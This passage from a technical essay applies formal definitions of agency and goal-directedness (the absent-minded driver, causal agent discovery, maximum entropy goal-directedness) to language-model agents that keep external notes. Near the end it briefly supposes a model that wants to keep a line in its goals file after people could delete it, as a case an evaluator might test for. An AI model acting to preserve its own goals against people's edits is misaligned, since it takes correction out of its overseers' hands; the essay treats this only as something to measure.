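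Extending their analysis to the payoffs 0, 4 and 1 is a short inference. Dividing the payoffs by 4 turns them into chances of success of 0 for the first exit, 1 for the second and ¼ for the motel. The driver without a note then succeeds with probability p(1 − p) + p²/4, which is again highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 1/3.

An observer can attribute the goal of getting home to this driver only by comparing him with other systems that have no memory. Among all systems he is far from optimal, because a system that continues and then exits always gets home. Without the restriction to memoryless systems, the drive home is not a permissible world, because the only permissible worlds are those in which, given how he chooses later, continuing and exiting are equally good at every point he might reach before succeeding.

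Even the restricted attribution holds for only one step. After the driver passes the first junction, in the updated world he is at the second, where exiting is certain to succeed. He still continues two times out of three, which gives him a ½ chance of success, and a driver who exited more often would do better. The observer can therefore attribute to him knowledge of the road's layout, but not the knowledge that he has passed a junction.

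The driver and the note together behave deterministically, so by the theorem there is some world for which they are uniquely optimal. They aren't uniquely optimal for the drive home, because nothing they do after arriving matters, but they are still optimal for it among all systems, so the general result on filtering applies. After the first junction, the observer can attribute to the combined system the belief that it is at the second, and the system acts accordingly. McGregor and colleagues prove the general result but don't discuss a driver with a note.

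The boundary also affects which beliefs the observer can attribute if somebody wipes the note between the junctions. If the note is outside, the observer can say the driver believes that a blank note always means the first junction is ahead. After the wipe, he continues because he falsely believes the first junction is still ahead. If the note is inside, the wipe isn't an input, so the observer's updated attribution is still that the system believes it is at the second junction, but the system drives on.

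### How much memory is enough

One bit of memory is enough for this road, but McGregor and colleagues argue that no fixed amount is enough for every task. They prove that filtering works for a restricted class of systems, meaning beliefs can update consistently, if the class is closed under splicing. A class is closed under splicing if, for any two systems in it and any history, it also contains a third system that behaves like the first until that history has occurred and like the second afterwards. Classes defined by a memory limit generally fail this condition, because the third system may need extra memory to recognise the history.

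Splicing is sufficient but not necessary for filtering, so McGregor and colleagues also construct a task for each memory size n on which filtering fails. The system must start with a special action and then repeat each input as its next action. There are n possible inputs, and copying them perfectly takes all n memory states, leaving none for the opening action. The best compromise is to give up copying the least valuable input, though McGregor and colleagues argue only informally that this is optimal at the start. After the opening, it is no longer optimal, because another system with the same amount of memory could come arbitrarily close to certain success. A system with n + 1 states does better on the original task.

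Storage capacity is unlikely to be the problem for an agent like the one in the cloud example, because a text file has an enormous number of possible states. The agent's memory is limited instead by what the model writes down and what the harness loads. If the agent sends the Monday email without logging it, then on Tuesday, like the absent-minded driver, it can't remember whether it has already acted.

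### Reading the store as a set of beliefs

Transducers describe only external behaviour. An earlier framework starts from the internal state, which makes the role of a store easier to see. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define a machine as a set of states plus a rule for moving between them when an input arrives. An interpretation assigns to each state y a belief ψ_y, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses h, together with a model φ(s | h) of how likely each input s is under each hypothesis. If the truth about h never changes, the interpretation is consistent when every possible move from y to y′ on input s satisfies Bayes' rule:

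ψ_y′(h) = ψ_y(h) · φ(s | h) / Σ_k ψ_y(k) · φ(s | k)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses k.

One of their example machines keeps separate totals for two kinds of observation, and an observer can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias. Another keeps only the difference between the totals, and an observer can interpret it as deciding which of two particular biases the coin has.

The same applies to a file in which an agent tallies idle and busy mornings. If the file records 14 idle and 6 busy mornings, it can represent a belief about the long-run share of idle mornings. If the agent stores only the difference, 8, the file would be the same for 108 idle and 100 busy mornings, so it can't represent that belief, though it can still represent one about whether the share is 70% or 30%. Starting from even odds, a difference of 8 gives odds of about 880 to 1 in favour of 70%, because each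 idle morning multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each busy one divides them by 7/3.

The definition Virgo and colleagues give applies to whatever state the observer includes, though they don't discuss external stores. The model alone has the same weights at the start of every session, so it always starts in the same state, with a single belief that no earlier session can have changed. If the observer includes the store, its possible contents become part of the state, and beliefs can change from one session to the next.

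However, the exact condition is probably too strict for notes written by a language model. Virgo and colleagues show that, at least for finite machines, only trivial interpretations exist unless some moves between states are impossible. A model that samples freely gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a store it can fully rewrite could in principle go from any content to any other. A log that the model can only add to would avoid this problem. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate Bayesian updating, which would suit language models better.

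### Permissible attributions and degrees of agency

None of these results measures how much of an agent something is. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which attributions are consistent but provides no way to judge whether one is better or more natural than another. They consider this a crucial omission because, in Dennett's view, the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

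A clockwork device that continues once and then exits is the same transducer as the driver with his note, so every attribution permissible for one is permissible for the other. The rise in payoff from 4/3 to 4 measures how useful the note is on this road, but it doesn't show that the driver has become more of an agent. Ranking systems by agency would need a further standard, such as how much an attribution improves predictions.

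McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of how well a system does given its limitations. That would require deciding which limitations to allow for, which resembles choosing a boundary. The driver is doing as well as he can if his forgetfulness is treated as a fixed limitation, but badly if it is treated as a fault that a note could correct.

The framework also makes no allowance for small errors. Suppose the driver with a note misreads it one time in a hundred. He is no longer optimal for the drive home among all systems, so the framework strictly no longer permits the attribution, even though the goal of getting home still predicts nearly everything he does.

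## Whether the system adapts when the world changes: the causal definition of an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects on the world. A driver who misreads his note one time in a hundred fits this definition, because he would still change his route if told that his home was now at the first exit. So does a firm that sets a price to maximise profit, because it would probably set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

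To apply the definition, an experimenter has to change how the world works and see whether the system adapts its behaviour. The result depends on which changes the system can find out about, and for an agent that keeps notes, this depends largely on its notes.

### Variables and mechanisms

The main example in Kenton and colleagues' paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the square it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite one. The square it ends up on is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse can't see it before moving. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

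D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value every time the mouse plays. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that fixes how it depends on the variables before it. X̃ corresponds to the slipperiness p, Ũ to the cheese odds q, and D̃ to the mouse's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues let mechanisms influence one another, although causal models commonly assume they don't. This lets them use an arrow from Ũ to D̃ to show that the mouse's rule depends on where the cheese tends to be.

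An object-level intervention sets a value once and leaves the mechanism alone, as when the experimenter puts the cheese on the left for a single round, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. A mechanism intervention is lasting. If the experimenter changes the odds of where the cheese appears for all rounds, the mouse can learn the new odds from experience, and the experimenter can work out its new rule by watching many rounds after it has finished learning. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the same distinction in terms of timing. Agents select their policies either before the intervention or after it, in which case they can take it into account.

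*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to agents that each see only some of the interventions. An agent that works in sessions usually has the same limitation. If it makes one move per session and keeps no notes, it can't tell a lasting change from a one-off, because it only ever has evidence from the current session.

### From experiments to a graph with decisions and utilities

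Algorithm 1 of Kenton and colleagues finds the arrows by testing every ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included. The experimenter holds every variable outside the pair fixed, varies the first, and draws an arrow from it to the second if the second's probabilities change. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs. The experiments produce the arrows D → X and X → U, an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and two arrows between mechanisms, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. The last two appear because a big enough change in the ice or in the cheese odds changes the mouse's rule.

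The algorithm then has to establish why the rule changed. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ counts as *terminal* if it passes two checks:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything after it, which suggests that W matters for its own sake.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything after it, which suggests that V was adapting because of its consequences.

Ũ → D̃ passes both tests. U has no downstream variables, and a mouse whose moves don't affect where it ends up has no reason to adapt them to where the cheese is likely to be. X̃ → D̃ fails because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once the cheese no longer depends on its position.

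Algorithm 2 uses these results to label variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's move is therefore a decision, the cheese is the mouse's utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the resulting graph is correct if, among other things, agents respond optimally to every change, agents never switch between equally good rules without a reason, and the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any function. Language-model agents don't meet the first condition. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds decisions but may also mislabel other things as decisions. Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote in the discussion under the group's announcement of the work that its main value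 is conceptual and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

### Why a frozen policy usually fails

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room instead of heating it. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The learned policy in general is not an agent, because it stays fixed after training.

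In the same discussion, Everitt describes a thermostat and a spinal reflex as inheriting their agency from whatever made them. He contrasts them with "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He calls his thoughts on this half-developed.

A deployed language model has frozen weights too, but its notes can change. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that builds a library of skills in an external store, points out that with fixed weights all adaptation must come from the input, and that the policy changes because the memory changes. "Policy" here must mean the rule that the model and the memory follow together, since the model's own rule stays the same. Whether a frozen model with a changing store is an agent therefore depends on whether the store is counted as part of the system.

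### The mouse with a log

Suppose that a language-model agent plays the mouse's part, with one move per session. Going right gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then reverses the cheese odds for good, so that q = 0.1. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.75 · 0.1 + 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.30, and going left with probability 0.70. A system that still goes right gets the cheese 30% of the time, and one that records outcomes and switches gets it 70% of the time.

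At the end of each session, the model logs its move, the square where it ended up and the side the cheese was on. Before each move, it reads the log and picks the move more likely to lead to the cheese, or goes right if both are equally likely. Some time after the reversal, it starts going left.

If the agent is the model alone, it fails the test. The log is an observation, and the reversal changes this input but not the rule the model uses to choose a move. The rule, "go where the log points", works for either set of odds, so the model has no need to adapt it. Testing the model alone would require a change that its rule doesn't already cover, such as a fault in the harness that swaps "left" and "right" whenever the model reads the log. The model would then go the wrong way in most sessions, and with one move per session and no other record, it could never discover the fault.

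The model with fixed memory also fails to adapt. The experimenter restores the same old log before every session, so the model always goes right and gets the cheese 30% of the time.

The model with changing memory passes the first check. When the log counts as part of the agent, the decision rule is whatever connects the start of a session to a move, and that rule has changed from "right" to "left". The model also passes the second check. If the moves stopped affecting where the agent ends up, the log would eventually show this, and the model would go right whatever the cheese odds were.

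Suppose the log instead records only which side the cheese was on, and the model always heads for the more common side. This agent also recovers to 70% after the reversal. But it would keep following the cheese even if its moves had no effect, so the arrow into its rule isn't terminal and its move doesn't count as a decision. It would also fail to adapt if the ice changed. If p fell to 0.25 while q stayed at 0.9, going right would succeed only 30% of the time, but the log would contain no evidence that the model should go left.

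The experimenter also has to prevent other people from writing in the log. If the owner notices the missed cheese and writes "go left from now on", the moves change in the same way, even though the owner adapted rather than the system.

### How long the system has to adapt

The log agent can't pass in its first session after the reversal, because it has no evidence of the reversal yet. How soon it passes depends on how much of the log the model uses to judge which side the cheese is more likely to be on. The figures below assume that there are 100 sessions before the reversal and that the ice doesn't change. They are calculated from the probabilities above, not measured in an experiment.

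| What the model goes by | First 5 sessions after the reversal | First 20 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last line of the log | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| Last nine lines | 33% | 60% | 70% |
| Whole log | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| Log frozen before the reversal | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An evaluator who stopped after 20 sessions couldn't tell the agent that reads its whole log from the one with a frozen log, because about 90 of the 100 old lines record the cheese on the right and it takes about 100 new lines to outweigh them. The agent that goes by the last line adapts almost at once, but it heads the wrong way in the tenth of sessions when that line is misleading.

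All three agents with a writable log meet Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the experimenter waits until learning has settled. Strictly, that means observing infinitely many rounds, but real evaluations can only run for finitely many. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) studies agents with fixed weights and a memory that a separate rule updates after each episode. One of its measures averages the score over only the last W of K episodes. With K = 20 and W = 5, the nine-line agent would score 70% on that measure and the whole-log agent 30%.

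An evaluator could instead treat speed as part of the result. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest intervening on mechanisms at different timescales and recording how quickly and how well the system adapts, which makes adaptation a matter of degree. For agents with notes, this seems better than a single pass or fail, provided the evaluator says which parts could change in the time allowed. Over a few months, for example, a developer might retrain the model on its logs, which would change the weights and make the training process part of what adapted.

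Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared adapting through context with adapting through weight updates. They gave a language model with nine billion parameters a stream of related tasks in each of four environments, such as fixing issues in one code repository or faulty queries to one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. With frozen weights and no retained experience, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. The best policy for keeping earlier attempts in its context raised the rate to 49.4%, and also updating the weights by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain was available without changing the weights.

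These results show that a frozen model can make good use of a record, but the causal definition of an agent also requires the system to adapt when the world changes. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't reverse anything partway through a stream, so the agents were learning stable facts about each environment. They also found that agents with retained experience often skipped inspecting and verifying the task at hand, though reinforcement learning helped restore these checks. An agent that skips them might keep following old notes for too long after the world changes.

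More time doesn't always help. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent which kept accumulating experience without consolidating it improved at first but eventually did worse than one with no memory. Whether a test favoured that agent would therefore have depended on when it was run. A store that keeps changing is necessary for this kind of adaptation when the weights are frozen and each session is short, but it isn't sufficient.

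### Learning within a session

The log example allows one move per session, so the language model cannot learn from earlier moves in the same session. If the agent makes many moves in a session, the earlier moves and their results are still in the context window, and the model may infer from them that the cheese has moved. The model alone would then change its behaviour, without a store or any change to its weights. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the highest level of a scale of adaptation borrowed from Dennett, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

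Whether the model alone passes the test depends on what counts as one round. If a round is a single move, the context helps shape the rule for the next move, and the model alone can pass. If a round is a whole session, the model alone fails again, because anything it learned in the context is gone by the next round. One could consistently reply that nothing adapted, because the model's rule for going from a whole context to the next move never changed. But this reply is less useful, because it would also imply that people never adapt. A person's entire life of learning could be described as a single fixed rule from experiences to actions.

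Suppose the model's standing instructions, written before the reversal, tell it to start by going right, and in each session it needs ten moves to notice that the cheese has moved. In sessions of 100 moves, it gets the cheese on (10 · 0.30 + 90 · 0.70)/100 = 66% of moves. A good note from the previous session would raise this to 70%. In sessions of ten moves, the model stays at 30% without the note, so the note would add the full 40 percentage points. An evaluation with long sessions will therefore tend to make the store look unimportant.

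Models may not adapt well in context. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a task much like the mouse's. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's shift away from the formerly better option was weak and varied widely, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), every model tested on a game whose rewarding option switched in a regular two-step pattern failed to recognise the pattern and kept making the same mistakes. Centaur is an unusual model and the other results are two years old, so newer general-purpose models may well do better. An evaluator can measure in-context adaptation separately by running the reversal within one session, with the store turned off.

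### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the definition never specifies what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that one can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithms find an agent only in the version that has them. Ryan Carey made a related point in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work. He said that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and he doubted that this question has an objectively right answer.

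Two graphs can describe the same moves on the same days, yet only one may contain an agent, depending on how we treat the log's contents. If we make the contents an ordinary variable F, with an arrow from F to the move, the graph contains no agent. The move isn't a decision, because the model's rule for using the log never changes. F isn't a decision either, because although its typical contents change with the cheese odds, they would do so even if nothing read the log. If we instead treat the log's contents as part of the mechanism behind the move, that mechanism responds to the cheese odds. The graph then contains an agent, with the move as its decision and the cheese as its utility.

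Everitt replied to Carey that a repeated game provides a natural division. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. Their graph starts with two rounds, and the choice and reward in round 1 affect the policy in round 2. They then remove the round-1 choice and reward, which turns the path through that reward into a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the round-2 policy. Finally, they merge the matching mechanisms of the two rounds, leaving a graph of a single round in which the policy depends on the reward's mechanism.

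The same steps work for the agent with a log, and they explain where a mechanism comes from. A mechanism is whatever earlier rounds leave behind that shapes behaviour in later ones. But the direct arrow reaches the policy only if the analyst removes both the earlier round and the log from the graph. If the log stays in as a variable, the arrow stops there. So Everitt's answer gives a principled way to find the mechanisms once somebody has decided which variables to include, but for an agent with a log, that decision is itself in dispute.

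Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of relativity. In one of their examples, somebody builds a thermometer from a designer's blueprint. The blueprint is the decision if the graph includes it; otherwise, the thermometer is a decision aimed at correct readings. They consider both descriptions reasonable. The number of agents can also vary. A learning system with one component that acts and another that advises it contains two agents in a detailed graph but one in a coarser graph. An agent whose notes come from a separate model could presumably also count as one agent or two.

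Their modelling advice requires variables to be logically independent, so that giving one a value never makes a value of another impossible. This means the log can't be a variable while its contents also count as part of the mechanism. An experimenter who set the log to "the cheese is always on the left" would already have fixed much of that mechanism. The analyst has to choose between treating the log as a variable and treating its contents as part of the mechanism, and the verdict is meaningful only together with that choice.

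MacDermott and colleagues respond by dropping mechanism variables and giving a graded score in an ordinary causal graph. An analyst using the score still has to decide whether the log is part of the agent or something the agent observes.

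## Maximum entropy goal-directedness with memory inside or outside the agent

MacDermott and colleagues' graded score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. To calculate MEG, the observer lists the system's decisions and what the system knows when it makes each one. If an agent keeps notes, both lists depend on whether the notes count as part of the agent.

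### How the score works

The observer starts with a causal graph and marks some of its variables as decisions. The parents of a decision D, written Pa_D, are the variables with arrows into D. They represent what the system can take into account. U is the utility function being tested, and π is the system's actual policy.

The observer also needs to predict what a system pursuing U would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would always choose the best option, so they consider every average utility that some policy could attain. For each one, they take the most random policy that attains it, measuring randomness as the expected sum of −log π(D | Pa_D) over all decisions. The resulting set of policies, Π_U, covers every level of competence from the worst possible to the best. Choosing the most random policy follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing beyond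 what the constraint requires.

With a single decision, the policies in this set have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the system observes. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues U. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. A costly mistake is always less probable than a cheap one when β is positive.

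The score compares the best predictor in the set with uniform guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here |dom(D)| is the number of options at decision D. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8. The predictor's average log probability is −0.50 (the negative of the entropy of an 80–20 choice), compared with −0.69 for uniform guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69.

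An observer who doesn't know the utility function can name target variables instead. The score is then the highest achieved by any utility function over those targets. When the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by a nonzero constant or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged. They also prove that

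0 ≤ MEG_U(π) ≤ Σ_D ln |dom(D)|

A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, as does any policy whose decisions can't affect the utility. A policy reaches the upper bound if it is either the only optimal policy or the only worst one. A mouse that always flees from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69, and so would an agent that always did the opposite of its notes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the scores of such systems a negative sign, but use the unsigned score for simplicity.

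The 2024 experiments were small. In CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid, an agent tries to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When the goal was a single square, an optimal agent scored 37.8 nats for goal-directedness towards the environment's own reward. Widening the goal to three squares reduced the score to 16.8, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9.

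When MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to search for the utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 35 for all four goal sizes, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower utility function described this behavior. The score for the single-square goal was only 34.3, whereas a complete search that included the true reward would have scored at least 37.8, so these figures are best read as lower bounds.

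The experiments also included agents that took some of their actions at random. The one that did so 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for goal-directedness towards the environment's reward. This is probably because MEG's predictors assign low probability to errors that lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent was as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. A language model could lose most of its score in the same way if it misread its notes as often when the consequences were serious as when they were minor.

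### A note that says left or right

The next two examples are calculations from the definition, not experimental results. In the first, a note contains the word "left" or "right" with equal probability, and the model moves in that direction 90% of the time. Its move determines whether it ends up on the left or the right.

Under the model-alone boundary, the note is an observation. Suppose the only target is the final position. A utility function over position can favour left or right, but it can't favour left on some days and right on others, so every predictor gives "right" the same probability p whatever the note contains. The model goes right half the time overall:

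0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5

The predictor's average log probability, 0.5 ln p + 0.5 ln(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5, which is uniform guessing, so MEG is 0.

If the note is also a target, the utility can be 1 when the position matches the note and 0 otherwise. The best predictor expects the model to obey with probability 0.9, and the score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.37 nats

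No other utility function can do better, because this predictor already matches the model's true probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues anticipate this case, noting that an agent that takes its goal from an instruction will show its full goal-directedness only if the instruction is among the targets.

If the agent includes one fixed note, say "right", it goes right 90% of the time. A utility function that favours the right predicts this equally well. MEG towards position is again 0.37.

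| Boundary | Targets | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | position | 0 |
| Model alone | position and note | 0.37 |
| Model with the note fixed as "right" | position | 0.37 |
| Model and note together, with unrecorded changes to the note | position | 0 |

The two scores of 0.37 are for different goals, following the note and being on the right. A system with the note fixed as "left" would also score 0.37 towards position, but for the opposite preference, so a score over targets means little unless the evaluator reports which utility function produced it. The score for a fixed note also doesn't show where the preference is stored. A model with no notes whose training made it go right 90% of the time would get the same 0.37, and the evaluator would have to change the note to tell the two apart.

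In the last row, somebody redraws the note before every session, and the observer sees only the moves. Each system with a fixed note scores 0.37 nats, but their mixture scores 0. The difference is the mutual information between the note and the move, which is how much knowing the note reduces the observer's uncertainty about the move.

The zero for the model alone also depends on the notes being balanced. If 95% of them say "right", the same model goes right 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 86% of the time, and its score towards position rises to 0.29. The model hasn't changed, but the instructions it usually gets now look like its own preference. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG reflects only the situations the system actually encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores. They suggest also computing MEG under interventions, but leave that to later work.

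### Counting the write as a decision

In the second example, a system sees a goal G, which is left or right with equal probability. It writes the goal in a note without error. Later, when the goal is out of view, it reads the note and moves to the correct side. The utility is 1 if the final position matches G and 0 otherwise.

If the agent is the model alone, it makes two decisions: what to write after seeing G, and where to move after seeing the note. The system reaches the upper bound of ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39 nats, although its policy isn't the only optimal one. It would do just as well by writing "left" for right and going right when it read "left". Both conventions are deterministic, so the set of predictors contains both. MEG uses whichever predicts best, and the straightforward convention predicts every write and move with certainty.

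If the agent is the model together with its changing memory, the note is part of the agent's internal state, and only the move is a decision. The agent has seen G and moves to match it, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is half the score for the same behavior when writing the note also counts as a decision.

The definition correctly counts the additional 0.69 nats, because an accurate note is evidence of a goal if the system will need the note later. If the owner repeats the goal just before the move, success no longer depends on the note. The most random successful policy then writes the note at random, so an accurate note adds nothing to the measure, and the total for both decisions is 0.69 nats.

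A raw score is therefore an amount of evidence, and it can be higher when the boundary counts more decisions or more options per decision. The effect is small when the model writes once and acts many times. A system that follows one note for 20 moves scores 14.6 nats if the write is counted and 13.9 if it isn't. The difference would be much larger for an agent that rewrites its notes in every session.

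### Dividing by the number of decisions or by the maximum

Dividing the score by the number of decisions or by the upper bound corrects for this in the perfect system, but each correction fails when the example changes slightly. The figures below are again calculated from the definition.

| System | Decisions counted | Raw score | Per decision | Share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect write, perfect move | both | 1.39 | 0.69 | 100% |
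| Perfect write, perfect move | move only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Perfect write, obeys the note 90% of the time | both | 0.99 | 0.49 | 71% |
| Perfect write, obeys the note 90% of the time | move only | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53% |
| Perfect system with 1,000 possible notes | both | 1.39 | 0.69 | 18% |
| Perfect system with 1,000 possible notes | move only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |

In the third row, the model writes perfectly but obeys its note only 90% of the time. The most random way to achieve any given success rate splits the errors evenly between writing and moving. The best predictor expects a 5% error rate at each step, which gives

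1.9 ln 0.95 + 0.1 ln 0.05 + 2 ln 2 = 0.99 nats

Counting only the move gives 0.37. Neither correction gives the same value for both boundaries, because the perfect writes raise the average when they count as decisions.

In the fifth row, the model can choose among 1,000 notes but always uses the same two. Many other notes would have worked if the model had read them accordingly. The most random successful policy uses 500 notes for each goal, so it gives the actual note a probability of 1/500. Writing the note then contributes ln 1,000 − ln 500 = 0.69 nats, the same as before. But the upper bound rises to ln 1,000 + ln 2 = 7.6 nats, so a flawless system reaches only 18% of it.

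Dividing by the number of decisions handles that case but fails when that number is arbitrary. A note of 20 tokens could count as one decision or as 20. The raw score is the same either way, since the probability of a whole note is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But if the move counts as one more decision, the average is 0.69 when the note is one decision and 0.07 when it is 20.

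Older designs with memory bits have the same ambiguity. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that the designer can either let the agent set all its bits as it acts or add a separate action for changing each bit. With two external actions and three bits, the combined design has one decision with 16 options and an upper bound of 2.8 nats. The separate design has five options at each step. Changing all three bits and then taking an external action requires four steps, with an upper bound of 6.4 nats.

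An evaluator could instead divide the agent's score by the highest score that any policy could achieve with the given utility, except when the agent can't affect the utility, because the highest score is then 0. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point about a mouse in a grid with no cheese. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0 for pursuing cheese, but 0 is also the maximum, so all possible behaviours are equally goal-directed in this respect. Similarly, an agent whose memory the experimenter has frozen can't affect the contents of that memory, so its maximum score for a utility that depends only on those contents is 0.

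A better solution is to count the same external actions under every boundary and treat the writing rule as given. The upper bounds are then equal, and differences in score are easy to interpret. Suppose the model writes the correct goal only 90% of the time but always follows what it reads. For the model alone, the note is the best information available, so following it is the only optimal policy and the move scores 0.69 nats. For the model with changing memory, the move matches the goal it originally saw 90% of the time, and the score is 0.37 nats. The difference of 0.32 nats comes from errors in the note. This method ignores any evidence in the writes, but it allows a fair comparison between boundaries.

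### When the memory itself is a target

Whether an evaluator detects a goal can depend on which targets they test. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of the runs. As a rough calculation, if we treat its route as a single choice between two options, that choice scores 0 towards reaching the goal, since both routes are equally good, but 0.06 nats towards the key. An evaluator who tested only the goal square would miss the preference for the key.

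Making the model's notes a target creates the opposite problem. If a model ends every session by writing "Session complete" when it could have written any of 1,000 notes, a utility function that rewards this exact text predicts the note perfectly, and the model scores ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. This is the maximum for that decision and ten times the score for the perfect move in the second example. Any other fixed text would get the same score. If the text depends on what the model has just seen, the evaluator can add those observations to the targets, and a model that writes deterministically again gets the maximum.

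MacDermott and colleagues warn about this in general terms. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough, so they think measuring a language model against the text it outputs would be uninformative. They avoid the problem by leaving the system's actions out of the targets. This is harder with external memory, because a file's contents are both the model's output and part of the world it will act in later. An evaluator who suspects that a model wants to preserve a line in goals.txt would need a target that writing the line doesn't settle by itself, such as whether the line is still there a week later, after other people have had the chance to delete it.

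Their theorem on "pseudo-terminal goals" sets another limit on what a score towards memory can show. Let D be a set of decisions, T the targets of interest, and S some other variables. If D and T are independent once S is known, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

The proof converts any utility over T into one over S by taking its expected value given S:

U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) · U_T(t)

Every policy for D has the same expected utility under both functions, so both lead to the same set of predictors. A goal defined over S can therefore predict anything that a goal defined over T can. MacDermott and colleagues give the example that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow.

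For an agent with notes, D could be Monday's write, S the memory and T Tuesday's outcome. If the write affects the outcome only through the memory, it scores at least as high towards the memory as towards the outcome. S must also include anything else that connects the write to the outcome. In the second example, S must include the goal G, because the model bases its write on G and the outcome counts as a success only if it matches G.

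The score towards the memory can also be strictly higher than the score towards the outcome. Suppose the model can write "left", "LEFT", "right" or "RIGHT", ignores capitals when it reads the note, and always writes the correct goal in lower case. Both spellings of the correct goal are equally good for the outcome, so the write scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats towards the outcome. A utility function over the memory can also reward the lower-case spelling, so the write scores ln 4 = 1.39 nats towards the memory.

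A high score towards memory therefore doesn't show that the model values its notes for their own sake. It would get such a score if it wanted only the outcome, or if it merely had a consistent style of writing. A higher score for Monday's decisions towards Tuesday's outcome than towards the memory would be more informative, because it would mean that the theorem's condition had failed and that Monday's session was linked to the outcome in some way that bypasses the store. The model might have sent an email, for example, or left a file somewhere else. The evaluator would need good estimates of both scores, because a search that finds only a lower bound could produce this pattern even without such a link.

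### Computing the score when memory is hidden

The published algorithms are for Markov decision processes, in which the system sees the complete current state before each decision, and the next state depends only on the current state and the decision. Under these conditions, there is exactly one most random policy for each attainable utility. The algorithm finds it by working backwards from the last decision. The value of option d in state s at step t is

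Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) · ln Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_t+1(d′ | s′)) ]

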